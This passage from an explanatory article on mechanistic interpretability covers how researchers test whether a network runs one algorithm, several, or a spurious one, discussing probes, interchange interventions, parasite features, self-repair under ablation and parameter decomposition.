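2. **Find inputs or interventions on which they disagree**, such as the swaps that made positional, lexical and reflexive lookup point to different clauses.
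3. **Fit all the candidates to the logits together.** Separate fits count shared patterns twice, and a summary such as distance irrelevance does not measure shares. The fit should include a few arbitrary predictors as a control, and the errors need checking input by input, because an average can hide switching.
4. **Locate each candidate's quantities inside the network** with interchange interventions, using only pairs of inputs for which the swap should change the answer.
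5. **Remove each candidate alone, then all of them together**, and also run each one without the others.
6. **Repeat over random starts and checkpoints**, without averaging the networks. Markov-chain networks trained on the same chains can develop different circuits, and an average over them would look like a mixture even if no single network contained one. Across checkpoints, measures such as restricted and excluded loss can show when each part appears.

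Step 5 removes A and B together because the results of removing each one alone are ambiguous. Suppose the right answer leads its closest rival by 10 logits, and the lead disappears when both A and B are removed. The table shows the lead that remains in three hypothetical networks.

| Relation between A and B | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
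| Each adds its own share | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| B compensates when A is missing | 8 | 10 | 0 |

In the middle row, the two separate losses (6 and 4) add up to the joint loss. In the last row they add up to only 2, so removing one part at a time would suggest that neither matters much. Accuracy would not distinguish these two rows, because the right answer stays ahead until both parts are gone, so researchers need to measure how far ahead it is. Haiku needs both of its routes for addition, so it would resemble the first row.

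### Quantities that are present but unused

A probe can find a quantity that the network never uses, and so add an algorithm that isn't there. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to extract digits. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the network outputs the digit in that position when N is written in base B. In base 16, for example, 255 has the digit 15 in both position 0 and position 1, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. The textbook formula is

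digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

which means dividing N by B^D, dropping the fraction, and taking the remainder on division by B. Three networks with different random starts averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

Linear probes recovered the formula's steps in a plausible order. At the token for D, a probe recovered B^D perfectly from the first layer's output. A little later, a probe recovered the quotient N/B^D, with or without its fractional part, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.96. The final digit appeared late, at the output positions, with an R² of 0.94. A linear formula applied directly to N, B and D explained only half of the variance in the quotients, so they were easier to recover linearly from the network's vectors than from the inputs.

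However, much of this information was present before training. Probes also recovered the quotients quite well from networks with random weights, and training closed at most about a third of the remaining gap.

Darade and Thorat tested what the output positions use by replacing only what their attention receives from the D token with the corresponding values from another prompt. If this route carried the quotient, values from a prompt with a different N would change the answer. They never did, and neither did values from a prompt with a different B. When only D differed, the network gave the other prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore take the digit position from the D token and do not use the quotients, even though a probe can read the quotients at that token.

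Darade and Thorat searched for the attention routes that the networks need and found that N, B and D reach the output positions mostly separately. With only those routes, accuracy was still 93.4%. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, so the networks might compute the quotient there. Their result rules out one place for the formula's steps, but the networks could still be using the formula.

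### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Interchange interventions test whether a network uses a quantity, but they depend on an alignment map, which specifies how the network's vectors correspond to an algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search restricts these maps to rotations and similar linear operations. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak conditions, unrestricted maps can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task.

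Two of these conditions explain why. The first is that different inputs always produce different internal vectors, so a complex enough map can identify the input from its vector and compute the algorithm's intermediate value. The second is that every possible output has at least one internal vector that produces it, so after a swap the map can supply a vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve the input and produce an output.

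This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia models for a task that requires naming the recipient of a gift. Their candidate algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. The maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

They then followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage. A linear map came close to a perfect fit only at the end of training, roughly in line with the model's own performance. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control, because if the same search scores as well on the copy, the score is not evidence of what the network has learned.

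The theorem guarantees only that a matching map exists. A researcher might still be unable to learn it from limited data, and it might not work on new inputs. Allowing only linear maps does not fully solve the problem, because a network may store some quantities in a non-linear form, which a linear map would miss.

### Spurious pathways

Even when restricted to linear maps, a test can find an algorithm that the network does not run. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the deliberately absurd hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. No competent model of English does this, but a model may well have one direction in its vectors that distinguishes "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether the verb is "is" or "are".

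An example with invented numbers shows how a map can join the two. The first coordinate is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. The second coordinate is −1 for any singular subject, and the model chooses "are" whenever this second coordinate is positive. The variable to swap is the position along the diagonal, the direction in which both coordinates increase equally.

| | Gender coordinate | Number coordinate | Sum | Verb |
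|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −2 | −1 | −3 | is |
| "The woman" | 2 | −1 | 1 | is |
| "The man" after the swap | 0 | 1 | 1 | are |

The swap adds 2 to each coordinate, which raises the sum from −3 to 1, so a difference in gender changes the verb. Gender therefore appears to control the verb, although the model contains no connection between them. The paper calls such a variable a parasite feature and proves that a linear map can construct one whenever the two directions exist and the inputs are well enough separated along the first.

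A more plausible hypothesis can fail in the same way. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right, and one natural algorithm for this has a variable for carrying the 1. If the carry is removed in 27 + 64, the model should answer 81 instead of 91. A search limited to rotations did not find this variable. When *Parasite Features* also allowed a linear adjustment of only two dimensions, swapping the carry's value worked well.

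Removing those two dimensions, however, left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. The geometry also raised doubts, because sums with and without a carry differed along one direction while the answer changed by 10 along a perpendicular one. The same carry signal could also be made to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which no carrying procedure would do. In a genuine case, verb agreement with singular and plural subjects, each input already lay in the region that produced its own answer.

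Llama may still have a carry mechanism that the search missed. The removal test is also less decisive because, as the paper acknowledges, other components might have compensated. Successful swaps show only that a subspace *can* control the answer, so researchers counting algorithms also need to check that the network depends on it in normal operation.

### Two descriptions of one mechanism

Sometimes two accounts of a network both pass the tests because they describe the same thing. The best example comes from a task that generalises modular addition. The network receives two permutations (reorderings) of five items and outputs the permutation that results from applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

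In 2023, *A Toy Model of Universality*, by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, explained these networks by representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a, so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying matrices. On this account, the network computes ρ(a)ρ(b) and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c)⁻¹.

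The trace is highest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations by the angles wa and wb, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

A year later, Stander, Yu and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. A coset here is a set of permutations that share some property, such as sending item 3 to position 5. On their account, neurons respond to this partial information, and the network combines many pieces of it to identify the answer.

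Three items are enough to show how one neuron can fit both accounts. Put the items at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, with item 1 at the point (1, 0). Each of the six permutations is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. The matrix's top-left entry is the horizontal coordinate of the corner item 1 moves to. It is 1 for the two permutations that leave item 1 in place, and −½ for the other four. A neuron whose activation tracks this entry therefore both encodes a matrix entry and detects a coset. Five items work the same way, with a four-dimensional figure in place of the triangle.

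Evidence that a neuron's weights come from a single representation therefore cannot exclude the coset account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues combined the two accounts later in 2024, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, so counting them as two algorithms would have been a mistake. They found that the weights contain sets of vectors that the representation's matrices move onto one another, as the permutations above move the triangle's corners. To check their account, they turned it into a proof of a network's accuracy that runs in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of their networks, whereas neither earlier account alone gave a useful guarantee.

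In the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, two candidate formulas both passed the tests, even though they require different intermediate quantities and so describe different mechanisms. The researchers also first found a part of the network that computes XOR, then asked which formulas it could be carrying out, and again found many answers. Several passing explanations can therefore mean a mixture, a redundant description or a weak test. Removal helps to tell these apart, because two algorithms with parts of their own should be separately removable, while two descriptions of one mechanism cannot be removed separately. As *Parasite Features* points out, an explanation can also be the only one to pass and still be spurious.

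### Components that compensate

Ablation is more likely to miss an algorithm than to falsely indicate one, because other components may compensate for the removed part, an effect called *self-repair*. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in GPT-2 small on the task of naming a gift's recipient. Three attention heads, called name movers, normally write the correct name to the output, and that name's logit is 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing all three heads reduced this lead by only 0.28. Eight backup heads, identified in earlier work, roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing them separately.

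To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head, both in the intact network and after removing the known heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the ranking depends on which circuit is missing and not just on how badly the network is disturbed.

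The method also selected useful heads in eight other models. But across different mechanisms, its ranking agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair (average rank correlation 0.12), and it needs a known set of heads to start from.

A backup may be closer to a spare copy than to a second algorithm. The backup heads in GPT-2, for example, do much the same job as the name movers. They may also be active before anything fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like repair is usually a steady opposition that was already there. They studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, a core of one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the verdict.

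Instead of deleting the core, they adjusted its signal by degrees. A dose of 1 leaves the core as it is, 0 sets it halfway between its values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. A later component's contribution to the verdict then follows approximately a straight line:

contribution = own + γ · dose.

Suppose that own is 2 and γ is −4. The component contributes −2 in the intact network, which counts against the verdict, but 2 at a dose of 0 and 6 at a dose of −1. Someone who compared the intact network with only one ablation would think that the component had switched on in support of the verdict, although the same rule determines its contribution at every dose.

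Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads tested on the recipient task followed the law, all with negative slopes. The evidence from the larger models covers only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components with recognisable links to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ for other tasks and components.

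Their formula suggests a better way to look for a second route, which is to measure the contributions of later components at a dose of 0. The core is then the same for the true and the false statement, so it carries no information about which one the model is judging. Any contribution that remains must depend on information from elsewhere. A clearly positive contribution at this dose is therefore evidence of another source of information, while a rise after ablation is only weak evidence of a second algorithm.

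More recent measurements suggest that both kinds of response occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. The net response of the backup heads grew, while the heads that normally suppress copied words did so less and less, until the suppression had almost vanished by the tenth removal. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected backup heads did not produce the backup response, so the loss of that input alone does not explain it.

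Self-repair therefore makes it necessary to remove components together, but removing enough components will break any network. A useful control, which Gong and colleagues used, is to remove the same number of other components whose loss does similar damage at first. Running each supposed route without the other is even more informative.

### Splitting the weights without a list of candidates

All of these tests start from algorithms that someone has thought of. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and write it as a sum of components:

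weights = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components and trains them to meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights. A few of them should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Each should also be simple, which in practice means involving few directions and few layers. To choose the components for an input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each one affects the output, and keeps those with the largest estimated effects.

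Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms of all three with small errors.

Two changes in a successor method, stochastic parameter decomposition, made the approach practical for larger networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the successor uses the simplest kind of component, which reads one direction and writes one direction. It also trains a function to predict which components matter on each input, instead of always keeping a fixed number.

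*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method searches for the most damaging way to remove components it has marked as unimportant, and trains the decomposition to withstand that removal. This guards against a decomposition that memorises the right output for each input. The resulting decomposition had about 10,000 active components, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text.

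One of their findings resembles a small mixture. A component in the second attention layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and looks back for particular earlier words. It works with two other components, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Because both respond to "it", both help the model recognise phrases such as "it is", and their contributions to the attention score add together. Nobody had proposed these two detectors in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues left the detectors' effects on later computations for future work, so it isn't known whether either would be enough without the other.

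Whether such a method could find a mixture of whole algorithms depends on which inputs each algorithm runs on. Consider a network made of two complete networks, A and B, side by side, so that its weights are exactly A's plus B's. If A handles some inputs and B handles the rest, one of them can be removed on any given input, so a method that keeps as few components as possible should separate them. If both run on every input, the pattern of use gives no reason to separate them. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues would still split the weights into small pieces, but its optional grouping step joins pieces that matter on the same inputs, so it would probably put A and B together.

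Parameter decomposition can also miss a spare route. If algorithms A and B would each give nearly the same output alone, the method can keep A and mark B as unimportant, because it selects the smallest set that is enough to produce the output. These difficulties make parameter decomposition better suited to switching by input than to additive mixtures or parallel copies.

The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model is also far from exact. With only the important components active, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12% of its training. A 20-step search for damaging removals found some that changed its predictions moderately, but a 320-step search found some that destroyed them.

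Larger models are harder still. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) compared methods for finding components in one weight matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model saw five examples of text, four of which activated the same component, and had to pick out the one that did not. With components from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it succeeded 20% and 22% of the time, respectively, when chance is 20%. With components from the paper's new method, which ties each component to a feature of the network's activations, it succeeded 62% and 57% of the time.

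Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and recovered parts of the circuit for naming a gift's recipient. One component detects repeated names directly, and another belongs to an induction head. Both feed the same later head, which steers the model away from the repeated name. Either component may be enough to detect the repetition, but showing this would require removing each one separately. The new method no longer requires the components to add up to the original weights, or unused components to be removable in any combination. Its components are easier to interpret, but it is less certain that they are the network's real mechanisms.

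The largest model decomposed as a whole in these studies is GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters. In models with billions of parameters, the methods can split single matrices, but that is not enough to follow an algorithm from input to output. Interventions for which known candidate algorithms give different outputs already work in open models with 72 billion parameters, so starting with a list of candidates is still the practical approach for current large models.
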